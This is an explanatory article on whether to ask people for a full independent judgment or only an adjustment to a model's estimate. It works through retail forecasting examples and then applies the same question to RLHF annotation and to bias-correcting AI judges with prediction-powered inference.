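# Asking people only for what a model's estimate leaves out

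## Two ways to ask a person about a model's estimate

Statistical systems such as forecasting software and scoring models often produce an estimate before any person looks at the case. People can sometimes improve the estimate because they know things that are missing from the system's data. An organisation that wants their help can ask them for a complete answer of their own or only for a correction to the estimate. Researchers in operations management have compared the two requests directly, and the same choice comes up wherever people check or train AI systems.

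Suppose a retailer's system forecasts sales of 500 units of a product for next week. The store manager knows about a promotion starting on Monday that nobody has entered into the system. Head office could ask her "How many will sell?", and she might say 590. Or it could ask "How far should the 500 move, and which way?", and she might say "up by 100". Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, call the first kind of answer a direct forecast and the second a private information adjustment.

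Either answer can be used as an input to the algorithm instead of as the final forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong treat human judgment this way, and they point out that it can improve the result even when people's own forecasts are less accurate than the algorithm's. So head office would want to know which of the manager's two answers is the better input, even though she may well be a worse forecaster than the software.

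### The terms, and a measure of error

The *estimate*, *m*, is the number, score or other output that the model gives before any human feedback, here 500. The *residual* is the true value *y* minus the estimate, *r* = *y* − *m*, and is positive when the estimate is too low. If the store ends up selling 620 units, the residual is 620 − 500 = +120. The manager's 590 is a *whole judgment*, a complete answer that she gives without reference to the estimate. Her "up by 100" is an *adjustment*, *a*, a stated change to the estimate with a direction and usually a size. It turns the estimate into *m* + *a* = 600 and leaves an error of *r* − *a* = 20 units.

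Perhaps the promotion added 100 sales, and a hot weekend that no one foresaw added the last 20. The manager could have predicted the 100, but no question asked the week before would have led her to predict the other 20. A residual usually contains some such chance variation, so even a perfectly informed adjustment will not remove all of it.

Past sales, price and the time of year are *public information*, which here means that the model has already used them in its estimate, though outsiders may never see them. The promotion is *private information* because it has predictive value and the manager knows about it, but the model has not used it. The distinction matters because adjusting a forecast for public information can lead to double counting. If next week is also a school holiday, and the system's forecast already includes the usual holiday rise, a manager who adds 40 units for the holiday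 counts that rise twice. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a review of the field, list double counting as one way adjustments do damage, but they also cite studies in which adjustments improved accuracy by adding important information.

A person's estimates also contain *random error*. If head office asked the manager about the same week on three different mornings, she might say 560, 630 and 580. These errors average to zero over many judgments, unlike a steady habit of guessing too high. They affect which question is better to ask, because "How many will sell?" makes her weigh past sales, price and season again in her head, which the system has already done and would do the same way every time. In Ibrahim, Kim and Tong's formal model, the two questions work equally well when the forecaster is perfectly consistent, but asking for an adjustment gives more accurate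 predictions when her judgments contain random error.

Judging whether an adjustment helped requires a measure of error. A standard one is the *mean squared error*, which is the average of the squared residuals. If the residuals for three weeks are +120, −30 and 0, their squares are 14,400, 900 and 0, and the mean squared error is 5,100. The plain average of the residuals is only +30, which understates the error because misses in opposite directions partly cancel. Squaring prevents this and gives large misses far more weight than small ones. Here the promotion week, with its residual of +120, accounts for 94% of the total squared error.

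If the manager adds 100 only in the promotion week, the residuals become +20, −30 and 0, and the mean squared error drops to about 433. If she also adds 30 in the week when the estimate was already 30 too high, that week's residual becomes −60 and the mean squared error rises to about 1,333. An adjustment that moves the estimate away from the true value is *wrong-sided*.

The measure also determines what counts as a good answer. Petropoulos and colleagues explain that the mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, while the median minimises the mean absolute error, which averages the sizes of the misses without squaring them. Suppose the manager sees a three-in-four chance that the promotion goes ahead and adds 120 units, and a one-in-four chance that it falls through and changes nothing. Her best adjustment is +90 for squared error, though she knows it will be wrong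 either way, and +120 for absolute error. If she is asked only "How far should it move?", she could reasonably give either number.

### An amount, a direction or a set of items

"What the model leaves out" can mean three things. It can be an amount missing from one estimate, such as the 120 units. It can be only the direction of an error, as when the manager is sure that 500 is too low but would rather not say by how much. Or it can be a set of items the model handles badly, such as every week with a promotion.

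*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applies human judgment to a set of items, to separate inputs that "look the same" to a predictive algorithm. For example, two weeks with the same season, price and sales history will both get a forecast of 500, but the manager can tell them apart because she knows which one has the promotion.

An amount includes a direction, but if a person gives only a direction, whoever runs the system must choose the size of the correction. If head office raised every "too low" estimate by 50 units, this one would still be 70 short, and an estimate that had been 10 short would end up 40 over. A list of badly handled weeks gives neither size nor direction. Head office can use it to decide where to look, but somebody still has to produce an answer for each week. Evidence that people are good at supplying one of these things therefore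 does not show that they are good at supplying the others. A manager might spot every promotion week but have no idea how much difference a promotion makes.

### Where human judgments enter AI development

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use human judgments in training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. First, people rank a model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several people ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for example by majority. The developer then uses the rankings to build a *reward model*, which can score any output, and finally trains the language model to produce outputs that score higher. People mostly compare outputs because their ratings on an absolute scale are inconsistent. The textbook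 *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that when a person prefers one response to another, training uses only the difference between the reward model's two scores, so people don't have to apply a rating scale consistently over time.

Researchers also use human judgments to check an *AI judge*, a model that scores or labels other models' outputs. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns researchers never to run significance tests on an AI judge's raw scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. The remedy is to have people label a small sample, use it to estimate the judge's bias, and correct the scores. In the simplest version, if a judge gives 80 responses an average score of 7.4, and its scores average 0.6 higher than people's on the 25 responses that people also scored, the corrected average is 6.8. The judge's score is an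 estimate in the sense above, and each human label yields a residual. But people give whole judgments here, and the statistician subtracts the judge's scores afterwards.

In the store, the till has recorded the true number by the end of the week, but most chatbot answers have no comparable record. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, annotators who provide evidence about some fact, and annotators who have a certain authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. Evidence about a fact can be mistaken. But if the annotators have the authority to decide the matter, there is no independent right answer for their adjustment to approach, and the residual has to mean the distance to a *desired* value instead of a true one.

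Human effort is scarce in both training and checking. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of one human preference comparison at $1.30, which is at the low end of what crowdworkers' pay implies. They put the cost of a comparison that models generate and label themselves at one to two cents. Specialists cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026), on checking AI judges with a small budget, gives a rate of up to $500 an hour for an expert oncologist, and some labelling tasks take several hours. The work is slow even without specialists. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited people for 800 hours of rating to check the facts in 1,918 AI-written sentences, and their raters checked about 25 sentences an hour.

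With prices like these, some developers collect no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, takes its rewards from an existing reward model. Results from Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this saving has limits, at least on some tasks. When they trained models to be helpful, synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and performance then levelled off. Human data overtook that peak for two of the three model families, but only at a budget of $13,000, and it never caught up with synthetic data on summarisation.

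Paying people doesn't reliably produce good judgments either. Two of the researchers on that project labelled the same 50 comparisons for each task, and they agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summaries, where chance agreement would be about 50%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and flawed reasoning as ways people can introduce systematic error into a training signal, and adds that the model may know more about the task than its human judges do. The problem is likely to grow. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, observe that oversight of AI still "bottoms out in human judgement" while the outputs people have to judge are getting longer and more complex.

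### Three positions

One response to this scarcity is to ask people only for the adjustment, on the grounds that the model already handles the public information more consistently than they can. A second is to ask people for independent whole judgments before they see the estimate, so it cannot influence them. A third holds that most estimates need no human attention and that people should work only on selected items. In Jain and colleagues' scheme, for example, human raters take the sentences on which the AI rater's confidence is low. These approaches can be combined. A retailer could ask for adjustments in promotion weeks and rely on the software alone in all other weeks.

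Much of the disagreement is over *anchoring*, the influence of a number or label someone has already seen on their next judgment. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that people who review an AI's proposed decision tend to approve it even when it is wrong. Dietz also criticizes unaided labelling, because the work is demanding and annotators tire and revise their standards as they go. Dietz proposes instead that people write the criteria and the AI applies them. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether anchoring reduces accuracy more than the random error of people who work alone.

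How well asking for an adjustment works also depends on whether people can separate what they know from what the model has already used. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, hypothesise that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's the same weight whether or not they have anything valuable to add. A manager who always settled halfway between the two would move the forecast as readily when her own guess was careless as when she knew of a promotion. If people behave this way, asking them for an adjustment may not get the private information it is meant to get.

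The case for asking people about only selected items depends on finding those items in advance. Shi and colleagues found that committees of three people, working without AI help, were right on 12.7% of nearly 4,000 items where the model was wrong. But their methods for choosing between the human answer and the model's added little on average. If people cannot reliably say how large the correction should be, it matters how useful their answer is when they say only "too high" or "too low".

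It is unclear how far any of this applies to language models. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong compared the two questions in experiments where students and online workers helped an algorithm make numerical predictions. But a preference between two chatbot answers has no obvious unit for stating how much the model's score should change.

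## The case for asking only for the adjustment

When head office asks the store manager "How many will sell?", her answer mixes her own reading of the public information (past sales, price and season) with what she knows about the promotion. The model's estimate of 500 already uses the public information, and more consistently than she does. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* argues that asking her only for the adjustment keeps her mistakes with that information out of the forecast.

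Whichever question the person is asked, the algorithm makes the final prediction and can give the answer full weight, a little weight or none. The better question is therefore the one whose answer carries more useful information.

### The model

Let the week's sales be the sum of a public part and a private part:

*y* = *p* + *v*

Here *p* is what the public information implies, and *v* is the effect of whatever only the manager knows. In the simplest case the algorithm works out *p* exactly, so its estimate *m* equals *p* and the residual is *v*. For the promotion week, *p* is 500 and *v* is 100, leaving aside the hot weekend that nobody could have predicted.

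The manager makes random errors with both parts. Call her error on the public part *e*ₚ and her error on the private part *e*ᵥ. Her direct forecast contains both:

*d* = *p* + *v* + *e*ₚ + *e*ᵥ

Her adjustment contains only the private part and the error that goes with it:

*a* = *v* + *e*ᵥ

For example, her 590 could be 490 for an ordinary week plus 100 for the promotion. She would then be right about the promotion and off by 10 on the ordinary week.

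The algorithm has its own figure for the public part and can subtract it from her direct forecast:

*d* − *m* = *v* + *e*ₚ + *e*ᵥ

Subtracting 500 from her forecast of 590 gives +90. This removes the public part but keeps her error about it, because nobody recorded that she was thinking of 490 and not 500. The direct forecast therefore becomes an adjustment with extra noise.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove three results about the difference in accuracy between the two methods. The methods are equally accurate for a perfectly consistent forecaster, because the algorithm would recover the same 100 from "600" as from "up by 100". Asking for the adjustment helps more when people make more random error in using public information, because the adjustment leaves that error out. It helps less when they make more random error in using their private information. If the manager can only guess wildly at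 what a promotion does, the algorithm should largely ignore her answer to either question, so a misreading of the season in one of them hardly matters.

So inconsistency alone isn't enough to favour asking only for the adjustment, at least in this simple version. A manager who read the sales history perfectly but judged promotions inconsistently would be equally useful whether asked for the full forecast or only the adjustment.

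### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this example are made up. Suppose the private part averages zero and has a variance of 100, so private events typically move sales up or down by about 10 units. The manager's errors on the public and private parts also average zero, and they are unrelated to each other and to the private part. Their standard deviation is 15 units for the public part and 5 for the private part. If the algorithm ignores her, its mean squared error is 100, the variance of the private part.

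If the algorithm does use her answer, it has to decide how much of it to believe. Write *x* for the signal it gets from her, which is either *d* − *m* or *a*, and let *s*² be the variance of the error in that signal. The final forecast is *m* + *wx*, where *w* is a weight. Its mean squared error is

(1 − *w*)² × 100 + *w*² × *s*²

The first term is the private information the algorithm loses by discounting her answer, and the second is the error it adds by using her answer. The sum is smallest when *w* = 100 / (100 + *s*²), where it equals 100*s*² / (100 + *s*²).

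For the direct forecast, *s*² is 15² + 5² = 250, the best weight is 0.29 and the mean squared error is 71.4. For the adjustment, *s*² is 25, the best weight is 0.80 and the mean squared error is 20. The table also shows the results if the standard deviation of her private error rises from 5 to 20, and if the algorithm gives her answer a full weight of 1.

| Answer | SD of private error | Error variance in the signal | Best weight | Mean squared error at best weight | Mean squared error at face value |
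|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 100 | – |
| Direct forecast | 5 | 250 | 0.29 | 71.4 | 250 |
| Adjustment | 5 | 25 | 0.80 | 20 | 25 |
| Direct forecast | 20 | 625 | 0.14 | 86.2 | 625 |
| Adjustment | 20 | 400 | 0.20 | 80 | 400 |

The adjustment's advantage is 51.4 when the manager has a good idea of what promotions do and only 6.2 when she does not. A formula for the gap shows where this comes from. With *A* for the variance of the public error and *B* for the variance of the private error, the direct forecast's mean squared error exceeds the adjustment's by

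100² × *A* / [(100 + *A* + *B*)(100 + *B*)]

This is zero when *A* is zero, rises with *A* and falls with *B*, in agreement with the three results.

The table also shows that a person who forecasts worse than the software can still improve its estimate. If head office replaced the software's number with the manager's direct forecast, the mean squared error would rise from 100 to 250. Combining the two with a weight of 0.29 on hers would lower it to 71.4. The improvement depends on getting the weight about right. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong cite a 1990 paper by Blattberg and Hoch subtitled "50% model + 50% manager". An even split would give 87.5 here, which is better than ignoring her but worse than using the best weight. If her private error were 20, the even split would give 181, and head office would have done better not to ask her.

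Adjustments also need a sensible weight. With a private error of 20, taking them at face value quadruples the mean squared error. A retailer that has just started asking for adjustments has no record for judging how much to trust them, so it may have to guess at a cautious weight for a while.

Another way to reduce random error is to ask more people. If ten managers all knew about the promotion and made independent errors, the average of their direct forecasts would have an error variance of 25, the same as a single adjustment. A retailer that would otherwise pay for ten opinions could therefore save a lot by asking one manager for an adjustment. With the larger private error, though, the average of just two direct forecasts would beat one adjustment.

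Real sales also contain chance variation, like the effect of the hot weekend. If this had a variance of 50, it would add 50 to every mean squared error at the best weight, giving 121.4 for the direct forecast and 70 for the adjustment. The difference would still be 51.4, but asking for the adjustment would remove 42% of the error instead of 72%. So in a business with very unpredictable sales, the improvement from asking for the adjustment could be worthwhile but hard to notice in the results.

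### The evidence

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong found support for these predictions in controlled experiments with students and with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their abstract gives the direction of the effects but not the tasks, sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports a claim about which question works better but not about how much an organisation would gain.

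It is also unclear from the abstract whether participants saw the algorithm's number before they answered. They could give an adjustment without it, just as the manager could say "up by 100" without seeing the 500, knowing only that the software covers past sales, price and season. If participants in only one condition saw the number, the comparison would mix the effect of the question with the effect of seeing the number.

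An experimenter also decides which information is public and which is private, and can make the boundary clear. In a shop, the boundary depends on which data somebody has recently entered into the system. Support from controlled experiments is therefore good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence that a retailer could use it without further preparation.

In an earlier paper, *Is Expert Input Valuable?*, two of the same researchers (Ibrahim and Kim, 2019) predicted how long hospital operations would take, using models based on physicians' forecasts, on data alone or on both. The models that used both did best, which suggests that the physicians knew things the data did not contain. But simple corrections to the physicians' forecasts did about as well.

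That last finding gives some idea of how much the adjustment question might have added in this hospital. If the public part in the earlier illustration varied a lot from week to week, with a variance of 900, head office would have a mean squared error of 200 if it could only rescale the manager's direct forecasts, compared with 71.4 if it combined them with the software's estimate. If she made no public error, with the same variance, rescaling alone would give 24.4 and combining would give 20. The hospital result looks more like the second example. Perhaps the physicians read the ordinary facts of a case fairly consistently, so an adjustment question would have had little error to remove. Or perhaps the hospital's data did little to predict how long operations take, so a combined model could not gain much from them.

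*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, which shares an author with the original experiments, comes closest to extending them. In its third experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tried to stop people from averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's, and to have them depart from the algorithm's prediction only because of their private information. Prediction error fell by 34%. Participants could see the algorithm's predictions and decided how far to depart from them, whereas Ibrahim, Kim and Tong leave the final prediction to the algorithm. So the result supports the advice to have people contribute only their private information, but it does not replicate the comparison between the two questions.

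Before rewriting its question, head office could also check whether the manager has any private information to collect. It could compare past weeks that looked identical to the software to see whether her forecasts were higher in the weeks that sold more. If so, she knew something the software did not. Alur and colleagues use this method to look for human expertise that an algorithm lacks. The check works with whole judgments, which many organisations already have on file.

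### Where the assumptions could fail

In the illustration, the adjustment question removes a public error with a variance of 225. But it could introduce new errors, for instance if people misunderstand it or have reasons to answer dishonestly. If those errors are random and unrelated to everything else, asking for the adjustment is still better as long as their variance is below 225 (a standard deviation of 15 units).

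**The person knows what the algorithm has used.** A manager who is unsure whether the algorithm accounts for the school holiday may count it twice. If she adds the extra 40 units every holiday, the algorithm can learn from past weeks that her adjustments run 40 too high in holiday weeks and subtract the excess, because the holiday is in its own data. But if she adds the 40 only when she forgets that the algorithm covers holidays, her double counting acts as random error, which the algorithm can't subtract. A list of the algorithm's inputs might help, though people often fail to separate what the algorithm has used from what it hasn't, even when they can see its prediction.

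**The software handles the public information well.** The illustration gives the algorithm a perfect reading of the public part, which no real system has. A manager who reports only her private information does nothing to correct the software's mistakes. Her direct forecast is noisy, but it includes her own reading of the public part, which can offset some of them. Suppose the software's error on that part had a standard deviation of 10 units, compared with 15 for hers. If the algorithm gave each answer the best weight, the mean squared error would be 120 with the adjustment and 111 with the direct forecast. The two would be equal if the software's error had a standard deviation of a little over 9 units. In this example, asking for the adjustment is better only if the software reads the public data considerably better than the manager does.

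A model's forecast might be weak for a new product with a short sales history. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at an American car parts chain, where people could adjust the forecasts that went into the inventory algorithm. Profits rose by 4.92% on average. The benefit was greatest for products with high margins, less historical data or large suppliers. The experiment shows that human adjustments can raise profits when an algorithm uses them as inputs. But some of the benefit for products with little history may have come from people correcting a weak forecast, which goes beyond adding only what the forecast left out.

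**The person answers truthfully.** A manager with nothing to add can answer "How many will sell?" with "505" and look diligent. If she is asked what the software has missed, the honest answer is "nothing", and if she gives it every week, she may start to wonder why head office employs her to forecast.

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models this worry. A worker predicts which of two outcomes will occur and wants his employer to think he is skilled. Skilled workers have better information than the algorithm, and unskilled workers have worse. The employer sees the worker's forecast and later the outcome. Without an algorithm, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no worker gains by departing from it, because the employer can judge him only by his accuracy. When the worker and the employer can both see an algorithm's prediction, disagreeing with it also becomes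 a signal of skill. If only skilled workers disagreed, any worker could appear skilled by disagreeing, so all of them would. In equilibrium, unskilled workers override the algorithm some of the time, against the employer's interest.

The effect can be large. Suppose half the workers are skilled and are right 90% of the time, the rest are right 60% of the time, and the algorithm is right 75% of the time. Solving Weitzner's equations for this case shows that an unskilled worker overrides the algorithm about two-thirds of the time when his own information disagrees with it. The algorithm is right in two out of three of those disagreements. Overriding it therefore lowers his accuracy to about 65%, from the 75% he would get by always following the algorithm.

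In Weitzner's model, workers choose between two outcomes and have the last word, so it does not apply directly to an adjustment that an algorithm then weighs. But an adjustment question exposes the manager at least as much, since her answer consists only of her disagreement with the software. If she padded her adjustments with invented reasons, and the padding had a standard deviation of 10 units, the mean squared error would rise from 20 to 55.6. That is a serious loss, but the error would still be lower than the 71.4 from an honest direct forecast. An organisation could probably reduce the temptation by making clear that "no change" is a respectable answer. It could also keep the adjustments away from whoever decides on pay and promotion.

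People can have other motives for skewing their answers. Petropoulos and colleagues list political interference among the causes of damaging adjustments. For example, a sales team afraid of running out of stock has a reason to raise every forecast.

The model assumes that the person makes random errors but has no steady bias. Suppose the manager's adjustments are always 10 units too high. If the algorithm applies its weight of 0.80 without correcting for this, it adds 8 units to every forecast, and the mean squared error rises from 20 to 84, which is worse than that of an unbiased direct forecast. If the algorithm first subtracts her average excess, the error returns to 20. A steady bias is therefore fairly harmless once there is a record of it, but a bias that comes and goes is much harder to remove. The algorithm can also correct a steady bias in direct forecasts, which is part of the argument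 for collecting whole judgments.

Petropoulos and colleagues name optimism as one bias. They also report that people see systematic patterns in random movements and adjust forecasts to reflect them. People pay too much attention to recent events and give too little weight to the long-run patterns that the computer has found. The adjustment question may encourage people to see false patterns, because if head office asks a manager to find what the software missed, she will probably look for something. But she could also see the same false pattern in last month's sales when making a whole forecast, and it isn't obvious which question this bias affects more.

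### How well people read their private information

The adjustment's advantage also depends on the private error being small. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews laboratory studies of people who had information from outside a forecasting model. In one, participants made a forecast and could then revise it after receiving a statistical forecast, temperature data or both. They responded to how well temperature predicted the outcome, but they did not use the information optimally or give it more weight as the task went on.

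People did better with hints in words. In a 1998 experiment from the same review, business students forecast a series of numbers while receiving rumours about where it would go next. They made good use of the correct rumours and quickly recognised the false ones. A false rumour made them discount the next piece of information, but the effect did not last.

The review calls the temperature result unsurprising, given how poorly people process numbers, and points out that an adequate statistical model would have produced optimal forecasts from the same data. This suggests that the adjustment question is more useful for things nobody has turned into data, such as a rumour that the shop across the road is about to close. A retailer with a calendar of its promotions should instead enter it into the software, which can work out the effect of a promotion from past ones.

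### Other ways to isolate private information

Forecasting researchers have a similar problem when they average several people's forecasts. If everyone has read the same report, its contents are counted many times in the average, and what only one person knows gets little weight. The researchers' remedies for this can partly replace the adjustment question.

One way to get the adjustment is to ask each person for two numbers. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) uses a procedure from Palley and Soll (2019) in which judges give their own prediction and also estimate the average prediction of their peers. Suppose the manager forecasts 590 and thinks that managers elsewhere, who haven't heard about her promotion, would say 490 on average. The difference of 100 reflects what she knows and they don't. She underestimated an ordinary week by 10 units, but that error is in both numbers, so it cancels out. If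 she had worked out the second number separately and made a different error, the two errors would not cancel, and the difference could be noisier than either number.

The method is meant for one-off forecasts with no record of the judges' past accuracy, where an algorithm would have trouble choosing a weight. The manager doesn't have to know anything about the software. However, the method isolates what her peers don't know, which may differ from what the software doesn't know. If every manager in the chain had heard about the same promotion, her two numbers would be nearly equal even though the software had left the promotion out.

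Peker (2022) keeps the question the same but changes the reward. Experts join a group with non-experts, and each expert's reward depends on the accuracy of the group's average. If two colleagues who don't know about the promotion each forecast 500 and the manager says 600, the average is only 533. She has to say 800 to bring it up to 600. In Peker's theoretical equilibrium, experts foresee that the average will give too much weight to shared information, so they exaggerate in the direction of what they privately know. The same incentive could distort answers to the adjustment question. A manager who learns that the algorithm counts only 80% of her answer has a reason to say "up by 125" when she means 100. If the algorithm then lowers the weight to compensate, she has a reason to exaggerate further.

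A third approach keeps the direct forecast and relies on the algorithm to interpret it. *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms* (Flicker, 2025) studies managers who must decide how much stock to order before they know the demand. The best order depends on the spread of possible demand as well as the expected sales. For example, if a missed sale costs the shop $6 and an unsold unit costs it $2, the shop should order enough to meet demand with a probability of 75%. An adjustment such as "up by 100" doesn't supply the spread. Flicker's method, called FIND, uses a history of past forecasts to convert the manager's single forecast into a full set of probabilities for demand.

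In eight experiments, FIND beat every other way of setting orders that Flicker considered, including the managers' own orders. In the last four, participants received their private information as images, colours and tones, and the method worked as well as it did with numbers. A whole forecast can evidently be a good input when the algorithm can use past forecasts to interpret it. But neither Flicker's abstract nor the special issue's summary mentions a comparison with an adjustment question, so it is unclear whether asking only for an adjustment would have worked better.

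## The case for independent whole judgments

Head office already knows that the software forecast 500, so the store manager doesn't have to do any subtraction. Head office can ask her for a complete forecast before she sees the software's number, and a computer can work out that her 590 is 90 units higher. She doesn't need to know which data the software used, and she can't anchor on its forecast.

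Her forecast also remains useful when the software changes. Suppose a new version includes the promotion calendar and forecasts 585 for the same week. Head office can compare her 590 with the new number as easily as with the old one. An answer of "up by 100" would no longer apply, because the new version already counts the promotion. If head office had kept the old forecast, it could add 100 to it and get 600, but that figure would include any mistake the old software made about an ordinary week.

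Whole judgments can also show that a model is consistently wrong. Suppose the sales database has lost all online orders, so every forecast the software makes is 15% too low. A manager who reports only the effects of promotions and local events will say "no change" in most weeks, and the error will stay hidden. If she gives whole forecasts instead, they will be well above the software's week after week.

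### Correcting an average

People who use AI judges often want an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that people would approve, and don't need a better score for any single answer. Statisticians have an old method for this that works with whole judgments. Write *Y* for the human label on an item and *f* for the model's score. The average label equals the average score plus the average gap between the two:

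E[*Y*] = E[*f*] + E[*Y* − *f*]

Scores are cheap, so the first average on the right can cover all *N* items. The gap requires human labels, so it comes from a random sample of *n* items. The estimate is therefore

(average of *f* over all *N* items) + (average of *Y* − *f* over the *n* labelled items)

Survey statisticians call this the *difference estimator*. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, cite a version from 1976 and note that the idea appeared independently in causal inference and machine learning. Machine learning researchers call it *prediction-powered inference*. The paper of that name (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it from averages to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. The correction that lowered an AI judge's average from 7.4 to 6.8 in the opening section is an example.

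The estimate is right on average however poor the scores are. If a judge gives every answer two points too many, the first part of the estimate rises by two and the second falls by two, so the error cancels. But the labelled items must be a random sample of the items being evaluated, and the scores must not depend on the labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses the second condition. A developer who rewrites a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with 200 human labels, and then uses the same labels to measure the judge's bias, will underestimate that bias.

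The variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*

compared with Var(*Y*)/*n* for the human labels alone. When *N* is large the first term nearly disappears, and the result depends on whether the gap *Y* − *f* varies less than the labels do. A judge that is always two points too generous is as useful here as an unbiased one.

The average of 200 labels with Var(*Y*) = 1 has a variance of 1/200 = 0.005. Suppose the model follows people's judgments closely enough that the gap between its scores and their labels has a variance of 0.25. With an unlimited number of scored items, the corrected average then has a variance of 0.25/200 = 0.00125. Reaching that precision without the model would take 800 labels. With 10,000 scored items and a variance of 0.75 in the scores, the equivalent is about 755 labels.

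Now suppose the scores have a variance of 1 but a correlation of only 0.3 with the labels. The variance of the gap is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4, which is larger than the labels' variance of 1. With 200 labels, the corrected average has a variance of 0.007, making it only as precise as a plain average of 143 labels. The developer would have done better to ignore the model and average all 200 labels.

### A weight on the model's score

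A weight on *f* prevents this. The estimate becomes

(average of *Y* over the labelled items) + *λ* × (average of *f* over all items − average of *f* over the labelled items)

With *λ* = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with *λ* = 0 it uses only the labels. The part in the second pair of brackets shows whether the labelled sample is typical. If the model scores the labelled answers higher than the rest, the sample probably contains unusually good answers, and the estimate should come down by an amount that depends on how well the scores predict the labels.

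For large *N* the variance is [Var(*Y*) − 2*λ* Cov(*Y*, *f*) + *λ*² Var(*f*)]/*n*, which is smallest when *λ* = Cov(*Y*, *f*)/Var(*f*). In the bad case above, the best weight is 0.3. It reduces the variance of the gap from 1.4 to 0.91, so the 200 labels give the same precision as about 220 labels used without the model's estimates. In general, with a correlation of *ρ* and the best weight, *n* labels give the same precision as *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) labels used alone.

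| Correlation of score and label | Worth of 200 labels, full correction | Worth of 200 labels, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

The table assumes that scores and labels have the same variance. The weight helps most when the model is poor, mainly by keeping the model from making the estimate worse. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) estimate the best weight from the data and find that the result is essentially never worse than using the labels alone or the full correction. But no weight can make a score very useful if it barely tracks human opinion. The model's scores need a correlation of about 0.87 with the labels to make 200 labels as informative as 800.

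### Results with AI judges

Many human labels are yes or no. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the difference estimator with an older method, *misclassification correction*, which measures how often the judge errs on good answers and on bad ones, then uses those error rates and the judge's approval rate to estimate the true share of good answers. They prove that the difference estimator always has the smaller variance in large samples. With the best weight, it has the lowest variance that any standard method can reach for yes-or-no labels without further assumptions.

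The methods can differ widely in precision. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, and the judge approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. By Chen and colleagues' formulas, an estimate that combines 200 human labels with the judge's verdicts is as precise as one from 263 human labels alone if it uses the full correction, 320 if it uses the best weight, and only 120 if it uses the misclassification correction.

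That last figure may help explain another result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. With the misclassification correction, no judge gave a lower variance than the human votes alone. Even when half the answers are good, which is close to the best case for the method, a judge has to classify more than 85% of each kind correctly to be worth using. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the judges closest to that threshold, so newer models may already exceed it. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

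Lee and colleagues use the misclassification correction because the difference estimator has a weakness that limits the reuse of old labels. Suppose the labelled answers for the same judge come from last year's chatbot, which was right half the time. The judge approved 60% of them, so its measured bias is +10 points. This year's chatbot is right 80% of the time, and the judge approves 78% of its answers. Subtracting the old bias gives 68%, which is much further from the true 80% than the raw 78% is. The misclassification correction gives exactly 80%, provided the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers haven't changed.

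A developer who replaces the judge can measure the new one's bias without more human labelling, by having it score the answers people have already labelled. Replacing the chatbot produces new answers, so people need to label at least a small sample of them. The simple formulas can also fail when the developer chooses which answers to label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of this work assumes the choice doesn't depend on people's earlier judgments, and develops a version for ranking models when it does.

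Gains in practice can be small. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, had language models predict how individual people would answer survey questions. In a survey of more than 2,000 people, the full correction failed to reduce the variance for most questions, and the best weight was zero for 26 of the 68. In a large political survey, the best weight was zero for 40 of 133 questions. Using the best weight on every question lowered the mean squared error by 3.6% in one survey and 1.5% in the other, equivalent to adding about seven and three people, respectively, to every 200. The models often predicted nearly the same answer for everybody, especially on divisive political questions, so their predictions were little help in telling who would give which answer.

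### Learning the correction from ordinary ratings

The difference estimator corrects an average but leaves individual scores unchanged. Whole judgments can also teach a system to correct individual scores, as *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) does for AI judges. Despite its title, the raters give ordinary ratings rather than residuals, and a computer learns from those ratings what correction the judge needs.

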